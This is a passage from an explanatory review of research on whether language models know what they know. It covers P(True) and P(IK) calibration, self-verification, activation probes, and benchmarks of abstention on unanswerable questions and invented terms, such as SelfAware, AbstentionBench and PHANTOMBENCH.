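Here, P(True) is the probability of "(A)". In a variant, the model also sees five of its own samples, one of which is the answer it has to judge:

```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: the Danube
the Rhine
the Danube
the Danube
the Elbe
Possible Answer: the Rhine
Is the possible answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The possible answer is:
```

Three of the five samples agree on the Danube, which is evidence against the Rhine. Measuring agreement among samples uses the same evidence, but here the model evaluates it itself. A low P(True) does not establish a knowledge gap, because the model may be right to reject the Rhine and still be able to name the Danube.

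The 52-billion-parameter model gave clearly higher P(True) to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But the probabilities were unreliable with a fixed prompt containing six solved examples. Most were near 50%, and almost every arithmetic answer scored above 50%, right or wrong. Using 20 examples from the same test made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but did little to help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

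Showing the model its other samples helped considerably on arithmetic, LAMBADA and TriviaQA, where answers are short. It helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where the model judges a whole written solution or program. One likely reason is that disagreement between samples is weaker evidence of an error on these tasks. Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models often wrote several different correct programs for the same HumanEval problem.

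The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the difference was greater for larger models.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

A wrong option picked at random from a multiple-choice test is often easy to dismiss. But a model has already given its own wrong answer a fair amount of probability, and the same gap in knowledge or misconception that produced the answer can make it look true. The model also has no explicit marker showing which text in the prompt it wrote.

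Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge the answers of models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers, which were the hardest to judge.

A model's errors are also harder to catch when they are close to the truth. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models rejected wrong songs less often when the songs had held that place the week before or after than when they were random songs from the top ten.

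### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues inferred from the growing benefit of keeping only answers above 0.5 that larger models improve at checking answers faster than they improve at producing them. This fits the common intuition that checking is easier, but the measure can grow for another reason. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, T the share of right answers it accepts, and F the share of wrong answers it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

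aT / (aT + (1 − a)F).

Suppose two models are equally good judges, accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones:

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The gain doubles between the first row and the second, although judgement does not improve. Brier scores can mislead in the other direction, by making weak models look good at judging their answers. The smallest models failed almost every HumanEval problem, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by always giving a P(True) of 0.

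The tests in which models judged one another's answers are better evidence, because they used AUROC, which does not depend on how many answers are right. They support the claim that judgement improves with model size. It is harder to say whether judgement improves faster than generation, because AUROC and accuracy are on different scales.

A more direct approach is to track how well a model can produce and verify the same fact as it learns it. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. At regular intervals they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and in most cases production caught up with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed,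 while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to confirm a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. That helps settle the disagreement, but the figures overstate how much better the model is at checking scores than recalling them, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. The researchers also supplied the wrong scores, so the model was not judging its own mistakes.

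The advantage can nearly disappear when models judge their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until a checker accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, and it was no larger for more accurate models, which were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checking worked best when the answers came from a different family of models.

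Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models have less to gain from self-checking because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This would also explain why an earlier study of older models found that the benefit of self-checking grew with the amount of pretraining.

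### P(True) on later models

Asking a model to judge its answer takes a second pass, so the method is worth using only if it beats the confidence already available from the first. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with the length-adjusted probability of the chosen option, using five small open models. The results on science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA were very different. The table gives AUROC for three of the models:

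| Model | Science: option probability | Science: P(True) | TruthfulQA: option probability | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | – | Lower than option probability | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | – | Slightly higher than option probability | 0.562 | 0.363 |

TinyLlama's score of 0.363 on TruthfulQA is worse than chance, so it tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. A model that has learned a popular myth may well choose it as its answer and then judge it true. Rephrasing the question as an audit raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The option probability without the length adjustment requires no extra computation and was often the better choice on TruthfulQA.

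P(True) did even worse on questions about data in tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 on the three models tested. For a Gemini model it was 0.507, compared with 0.812 when the model stated its confidence in words or numbers. So P(True), like stated confidence, can fail to reflect information that the model has.

Model size matters less in some tests than it did for Kadavath and colleagues. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports results for four open models and one frontier model on three sets of questions. With the best method for each model, models of every size ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well. When a model compared several of its own answers and picked one, its picks were among the most accurate, but the scores from the comparison were a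 poor guide to which picks were right. Having the model judge the picked answer separately from the others gave a better ranking in five of six cases.

Facts that change over time cause a different kind of failure. Davidson and colleagues taught their models an invented fact, then trained them on a new version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but still accepted the old one as true when asked to verify it. The new training text left out the fact that the old answer was wrong, as real news reports often do.

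*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The models got better at judging their solutions, and the solutions improved too.

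## Can a model tell in advance which questions it will get right?

If a model could tell before answering which questions it would get wrong, it could pass them to a search engine or a person. P(True) can't be used for this because it is calculated for a proposed answer, so Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the chance of answering correctly, from the question alone.

For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model at temperature 1 and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a value head, a small extra output layer that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability that the model knows the answer, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model.

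The mixture of labels teaches the head to predict a frequency. If a share s of the sampled answers is right and the head outputs p, the average loss on that question is

L(p) = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = s. With 20 right answers out of 30, the loss is 0.64 at p = 0.67 and 0.84 at p = 0.90, so training penalises overconfidence even on questions the model usually gets right.

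The researchers also asked the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and had it reply with a percentage. They hoped a few examples in the prompt would make this work on new kinds of question. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head, which needs fine-tuning because it starts out untrained.

P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, which it can sometimes do without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans. If a model responds to "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" by picking a number in that range at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time, because about that proportion of the numbers are composite.

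### From trivia to other tasks

After training on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on TriviaQA questions it had not seen. The researchers then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on every task except GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. To calculate AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

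| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trivia training only | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia alone gave the model some ability to rank questions on every task by how likely it was to answer them correctly, and larger models generalised better. The model ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, probably because hard sums are easy to spot from the length of the numbers. Its ranking was much weaker on the other three tasks until training covered a wider range of questions. The wider training also improved its ranking on GSM8K, although neither version of the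 model had trained on that task.

Calibration carried over less well than ranking. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to almost every question, including those it could answer, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always saying 50%. On new tasks it was mostly underconfident. Broader training improved calibration on GSM8K, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident. (The Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems and a low P(IK) on those costs little.)

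One likely reason is that the right level of confidence depends on how hard a task is overall, whereas the ranking does not. In terms of odds,

odds of being right, given the question = overall odds of being right × strength of the evidence in the question.

Suppose a model learns P(IK) on a task where it gets half the questions right, so the overall odds are 1 to 1. For three questions with evidence that multiplies those odds by 0.5, 1 and 2, it should predict 33%, 50% and 67%. On a new task where it gets 90% right, the overall odds are 9 to 1, and the correct predictions for the same evidence are 82%, 90% and 95%. If it keeps predicting 33%, 50% and 67%, it ranks the questions perfectly but is badly underconfident about all of them. This can't fully explain the result on LAMBADA, where the ranking was also poor.

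If the predicted probabilities are mostly just too high or too low overall, a few marked answers from the new task should fix them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found this with a Qwen3 model trained on MMLU exam questions to predict whether other models' answers were right. On TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 compared with 0.895), but its calibration error was higher (0.105 compared with 0.023). Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the error to 0.031. This predictor saw the answers as well as the questions, so its task was easier than P(IK).

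### Articles and hints

Whether a model can answer a question also depends on what else is in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", and the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the model had been trained only on questions without supporting text. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK). Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

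The researchers also added hints to GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct worked solution. Hints taken from the model's own failed attempts, which led to a wrong answer, produced lower scores than good hints but still misled the model somewhat. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK). The model with broader training responded more consistently than the one trained only on trivia.

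So P(IK) measures more than how obscure a topic sounds. But an article containing the answer makes a question easier for anyone, so even a person who knew nothing about the model would raise their estimate of its chances. The effect of articles and hints is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything specifically about itself.

### Self-knowledge or general difficulty?

Most models find the same questions hard, so a model that had learned only general difficulty would still predict its own results well. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared a pair of models, A and B, with 12 billion weights each and the same architecture, but different pretraining data. One had read a high-quality dataset four times. The other had read it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training both to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA, the researchers looked only at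 test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

| Test questions | Number | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B right, A wrong | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group of questions. The result is therefore good evidence that P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but the amount is small. The differences are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, and both models' averages are below 0.5 even on the questions they got right.

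In another test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. If a model has private information about what it knows, it should be the better starting point for predicting its own results. The table gives the AUROC:

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own results better than A predicted them, but A was no better than B at predicting A's results. B may have been a slightly better predictor in general, which would have hidden a small advantage for A and exaggerated B's. Averaging the two differences cancels this out and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for models predicting their own results. That is tiny compared with the roughly 0.36 by which the models beat chance, and it comes from a single pair of models.

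### Can another model predict just as well?

Xiao and colleagues repeated the swap with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. They fine-tuned each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it or the other model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did about as well, with 78.2%. Neither had a clear advantage in predicting itself. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

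Llama answered about 78% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it would succeed would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. Measuring accuracy could therefore easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. Again using only the question, it beat predictors trained on one model's record by about 2 percentage points. Other models' successes and failures therefore help to predict a model's own, as one would expect if models mostly get the same questions wrong.

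Aijaz and colleagues mapped the knowledge boundaries of Llama-3.1-8B, two of Google's Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and found that the models lacked many of the same facts. For each pair of models from different families, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts both models lacked divided by the number at least one lacked. It was between 0.75 and 0.91. The overlap in facts the models knew was lower, at 0.16 to 0.61.

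Some of this contrast is arithmetic. If two models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, both would lack 72% of them and at least one would lack 98%, giving an overlap of 0.74 for unknown facts but only 0.08 for known ones. Compared with chance, models overlap more in what they know than in what they don't. On the Arabic questions, the overlap was 5 to 12 times chance for known facts and 1.1 to 1.6 times chance for unknown ones.

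Even so, one model's gaps are a good guide to another's. When Aijaz and colleagues used the facts one model didn't know to flag those that a model from a different family wouldn't know, 76% to 99% of the flags were right. This was 4 to 22 percentage points better than flagging every fact. A predictor could therefore find most of a model's gaps on this kind of question without any information about that model.

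The researchers' probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Llama, 0.92 on the smaller Gemma model and 0.89 on the larger one. Popularity alone gave at most 0.60, but the researchers measured it by Wikipedia page views, which are a crude guide to how often a fact appears in training text. The probes may therefore still have relied partly on how obscure a fact is.

Reasoning models also wrote longer reasoning for facts they did not know. Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 reasoning tokens for Arabic facts it did not know and 561 for those it knew, while gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210. Qwen3.6 showed no such difference. The extra reasoning rarely helped, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

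Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that attempts a question only if a trial answer is right. On the Arabic questions, it reduced Gemma-4-12B's confident wrong answers from 90.3% of all questions to 1.6%. However, the simulation checked the trial answer against the correct one, which a real system would not have. The reduction shows what a nearly perfect predictor could achieve, but it is little evidence of how close models are to having one.

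### Questions on which models disagree

If models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, a test on all the questions can hide a model's self-knowledge. An outside model's activations may contain information about whether the outside model knows the answer, and this usually holds for the tested model too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found this kind of agreement on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

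Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over the other model's. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe using the other model's activations could then have learned to detect whether that model knew the answer and predict the opposite.

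On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its correct answers better than other models' activations did, on all three datasets. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best probe on another model's activations and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, which fits the idea that the signal comes from the model retrieving a fact from memory. On maths problems, a model's own activations gave no advantage, probably because the difficulty depends on the problem's structure, which any model's activations can capture.

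This is the best evidence that models have some private information about what they know, but it is also evidence that they have very little. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own probe had an AUROC 0.034 higher than the best outside probe on TriviaQA, an improvement that closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. Those figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the outside probe, so even Gemma's own activations predicted its results barely better than chance on the questions where self-knowledge matters most. At the best single layer, the advantage rose to 0.081, but the AUROC was still below 0.6.

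Other studies also find that activations reflect a question's general difficulty more strongly than whether the model will get it right. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that probes could predict how hard people find competition maths problems, with a correlation of up to 0.88. For GSM8K problems, where the difficulty ratings came from language models' attempts, the best correlation was 0.58. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared human difficulty with the model's own success rate on a single set of maths problems. Probes could predict both, but they predicted the model's success less accurately, and did worse still as gpt-oss models reasoned for longer. This makes sense, because a model that reasons for a long time may solve a problem that looked too hard at the start.

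Probes can also rely on patterns in the questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much these patterns contributed to predicting false answers, and found that the model's own contribution was much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

### Predictions about behaviour

The same problem appears when models predict things other than their own accuracy. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of how they would behave correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of what other models predicted about themselves was a better forecast of a model's behaviour than its own prediction. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models could predict which considerations would decide their forecasts of future events. They were only about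 one percentage point better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's.

Some evidence points the other way. Ashuach and colleagues describe earlier work in which models fine-tuned on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could. But this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently carry over to new tasks.

### Asking the model directly

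Users can't train a value head or a probe on a commercial chatbot, but they can ask whether it knows how to answer a question. The knowledge-boundary test in *AwarenessBench* does this with 453 very hard questions, mostly in science and maths, and compares the model's "yes" or "no" with whether its answer was right. The score is

(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all answers.

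This scoring rewards a model for knowing its overall success rate, even if it can't tell which questions it will get right. A model that gets 30% of the questions right would score 70% by always answering "no". Choosing "yes" or "no" at random would score 50% on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The test's stated random baseline of 20.2% is therefore much too low, and a model could beat it without any self-knowledge.

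The benchmark combines this test with three others into a self-awareness score. The others measure whether a model recognises its own writing, knows what it is physically unable to do, and gives stable answers about its preferences. A model's combined score therefore doesn't show how well it judged what it knew.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. Even the lowest-scoring of three human groups beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, but the 36 people in the main study took only one of the four self-awareness tests, which had 15 questions on knowledge boundaries. The researchers left out two of the other tests for people, and gave them an automatic 100% for recognising their own writing after three pilot participants had all scored perfectly.

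## Can a model recognise questions that have no known answer?

Researchers have to find out what a model knows before they can test whether it recognises its own knowledge gaps. Unanswerable questions avoid this step, because nobody knows the answers and every model should decline. An early test, part of BIG-Bench, had 23 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each. According to Yin and colleagues, models barely did better than random guessing. But the test was too small to reveal much, because random guessing on 46 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, would give a score above 60% about one time in ten.

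### The SelfAware dataset

Yin and colleagues built SelfAware as a larger and more varied test. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and three annotators judged each one independently, using search engines if they wished. The dataset keeps the 1,032 questions that all three considered unanswerable. The researchers sorted a sample of 100 into five categories:

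| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How God was born from nothingness |
| Imagination | 15% | What the fastest transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long John's 24 dollars will last if he spends 3 or 5 dollars a week |

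Some of these labels are debatable. John's money would last eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five weeks at 5 dollars, so a model that gave both figures would be answering well rather than overlooking missing information.

The 2,337 answerable questions come from three existing datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. They were chosen because they were the closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions, as measured by a program called SimCSE.

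Yin and colleagues used the same program to detect uncertainty in the models' replies. It compared short chunks of each reply with 16 stock sentences, such as "There is no definitive answer" and "I'm not sure", and counted the reply as uncertain if any similarity exceeded 0.75. In a check on 100 replies, this threshold produced no false alarms but missed 15% of the uncertain replies. All the stock sentences came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, so the program may have missed more uncertain replies from some other models. One of the stock sentences, "The answer is unknown", also appeared in the instructions for the test.

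The researchers tested 20 models and scored them by F1 on detecting the unanswerable questions. Larger GPT-3 and InstructGPT models scored higher than smaller ones. Instruction tuning also helped. The InstructGPT models beat the GPT-3 models, and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights, beat the original LLaMA with 65 billion. Adding instructions and solved examples to the prompt raised scores too. GPT-4 did best among the models tested without examples, with an F1 of 75.47%, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

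*Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) introduced a similar dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, on which GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.762 and the older GPT-3.5 had 0.747.

### What the SelfAware score means

A model that always replied "unknown" would have a recall of 100% on SelfAware and a precision of about 31% (1,032/3,369). Its F1 would be about 47%, which is a more sensible baseline than zero.

A model with perfect self-knowledge would not score much higher. If it could answer 42.64% of the answerable questions, as GPT-4 did, and declined only the questions it could not answer, it would decline all 1,032 unanswerable questions and about 1,340 answerable ones. Those 1,340 would count as mistakes:

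F1 = (2 × 1,032) / (2 × 1,032 + 1,340) ≈ 61%

GPT-4 scored 75.47%, and would have scored about 15 points lower if it had been perfectly honest about what it didn't know. Weaker models would lose even more. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-001 got 10.61% of the answerable questions right, and perfect self-knowledge would have given it an F1 of about 50%, hardly better than always replying "unknown". SelfAware therefore tests whether a model can recognise a certain type of question, and is weak evidence of whether it knows its own limits. Some researchers still treat it as a test of self-knowledge. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), for example, describes it as a test of the model's own knowledge and "not of the world".

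The comparison with people is also unreliable. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a random sample of only 100 questions. If about 31 of them were unanswerable, as in the full dataset, its score corresponds to 20 correct detections and 13 mistakes. Detecting two more unanswerable questions would have raised its F1 score to 80%.

The human score has a more serious problem. Each volunteer judged 100 questions, and their precision and recall are consistent with each other only if 69 of those questions counted as cases to detect. Only 31% of SelfAware's questions are unanswerable, so a random sample of 100 would almost never contain 69 unanswerable ones. If this sample did, always replying "unknown" would have earned an F1 of 82%, close to the human average.

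More likely, the researchers accidentally scored the volunteers on detecting answerable questions instead of unanswerable ones, since a random sample of 100 questions would contain about 69 answerable ones. If so, scoring the volunteers in the same way as the models would give them F1s of 72% and 76%, about the same as GPT-4. Under either explanation, the reported nine-point gap is not good evidence that people were better at this task.

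### Recognising the question or recognising the gap

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how well the wording of SelfAware's questions predicts whether they are answerable. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question, ignoring their order, and no information about any language model separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Probes on the activations of five small open models reached 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that success could come from the same differences in vocabulary.

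Matched questions reduce this problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) takes solvable language puzzles and makes an unsolvable version of each by deleting one example, so the two versions differ only in that example.

Wagner also compared a model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions with its ability to predict its own errors. He sorted SelfAware's questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that nobody can answer. The model gave higher probability to its correct answers, but about the same probability to its wrong answers as to its replies to unanswerable questions. The probe for answerability gave unanswerable questions low scores but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model could therefore be good at one task and poor at the other, and a single confidence threshold would work badly for at least one of them.

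Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested both abilities at once in 18 models. The prompt told each model to answer if it could, to reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and to reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but too hard for it. For factual questions, they combined SelfAware's unanswerable questions with difficult ones that usually require a web search, which the models could not use. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models:

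| Model | Detecting unanswerable questions | Detecting its own gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Always replying "Data Uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 |

All 18 models were better at detecting unanswerable questions than at detecting gaps in their own knowledge. In the first column, most of these models scored only a few points higher than a program that gives the same reply every time. That program's score, shown in the last row, follows from the scoring formula.

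The results were different for maths problems, where GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 for recognising problems that were too hard for it and 60.2 for recognising problems with missing information. Reasoning did not reliably help. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits in maths, compared with 84.8 for the version that does not. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning may lead models to treat every problem as solvable, and to treat the question as faulty when they fail to find a solution.

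### AbstentionBench

By 2025, questions with no known answer had become the easy cases. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, and found near-perfect recall on the BIG-Bench questions that had once reduced models to guessing. The models struggled in the other five situations that the benchmark covers:

- The question rests on a false assumption.
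- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a detail needed for the answer.
- The user's meaning is unclear.

The researchers created questions with missing context by deleting all but the final sentence of maths and science problems. For example, "Anna has 12 apples and gives away a third of them. How many does she have left?" would become "How many does she have left?" A good reply would ask for the missing numbers. This counts as abstention here, as does pointing out a false assumption.

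Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have influenced how it judged borderline replies. The main score was recall. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the tested models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

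Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Llama 3.1's average recall was 0.66 with 8 billion weights, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average, 0.71. Recall was almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models from which their developers had built them:

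| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, built from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. It fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

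Two comparisons are not enough to conclude that reasoning always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, about the same as most of the ordinary models. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of each model after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered recall only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large model and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small one. The much larger drops in the two earlier comparisons may therefore depend on the examples the developers used for fine-tuning.

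### Things that do not exist

A question about an invented disease can look exactly like a question about a real one, so its wording provides much less evidence that it has no answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are events, places and creative works. Their program combined parts of real names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

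The researchers asked 23 models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They tested six small open models on the whole benchmark and the others on parts of it. A language model judged the replies, and any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates of some of the models on about 1,000 invented terms:

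| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Most models did far better when asked directly whether a term existed than when the question assumed that it did. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when the question assumed they did. The model could therefore recognise that something was wrong with many of the terms, but did not do so unprompted. Newer Gemini models were no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at this task.

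The rates for meaning may be somewhat too high, because a reader can work out what some of the invented terms would mean. For example, levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a reasonable interpretation of "levamisole dermatitis". The benchmark accepts a reply that presents the meaning as a guess from the parts of the name, but not one that presents it as established fact.

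Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose again at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS 20B, which explained 55% of the terms at the low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. However, these figures leave out runs where the model reached its token limit before answering.

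Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, had a hallucination rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original. But SaulLM, a legal model built from Mistral 7B, had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral.

Jung and Gonen also asked about common real terms, to check whether models abstained often on every kind of question. Most models abstained much less often on real terms, but the three with the best scores on invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones.

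The researchers also tested rare real concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those on common ones. Models may therefore be responding to how unfamiliar a name is, with little ability to tell invented concepts from rare ones. Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning for users who need to know which replies to trust.

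Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies that abstained and found that 11 still contained false claims about related topics. They also noticed that chatbots that search the web before replying often avoid inventing an explanation, because the search finds nothing. Search is less helpful for rare things that do exist, and some hospitals and government agencies cannot allow it.

### False assumptions and current models

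A question about a real thing can also have no correct answer because it assumes something false. Wagner tested models on such questions with CREPE, a set of questions people had asked on Reddit. Questions with and without false assumptions came from the same forum, and the word-based classifier that had reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware reached only 0.59 on CREPE. The AUROC of probes on the models' activations fell from almost perfect to between 0.69 and 0.73. Asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound gave at best 0.67.

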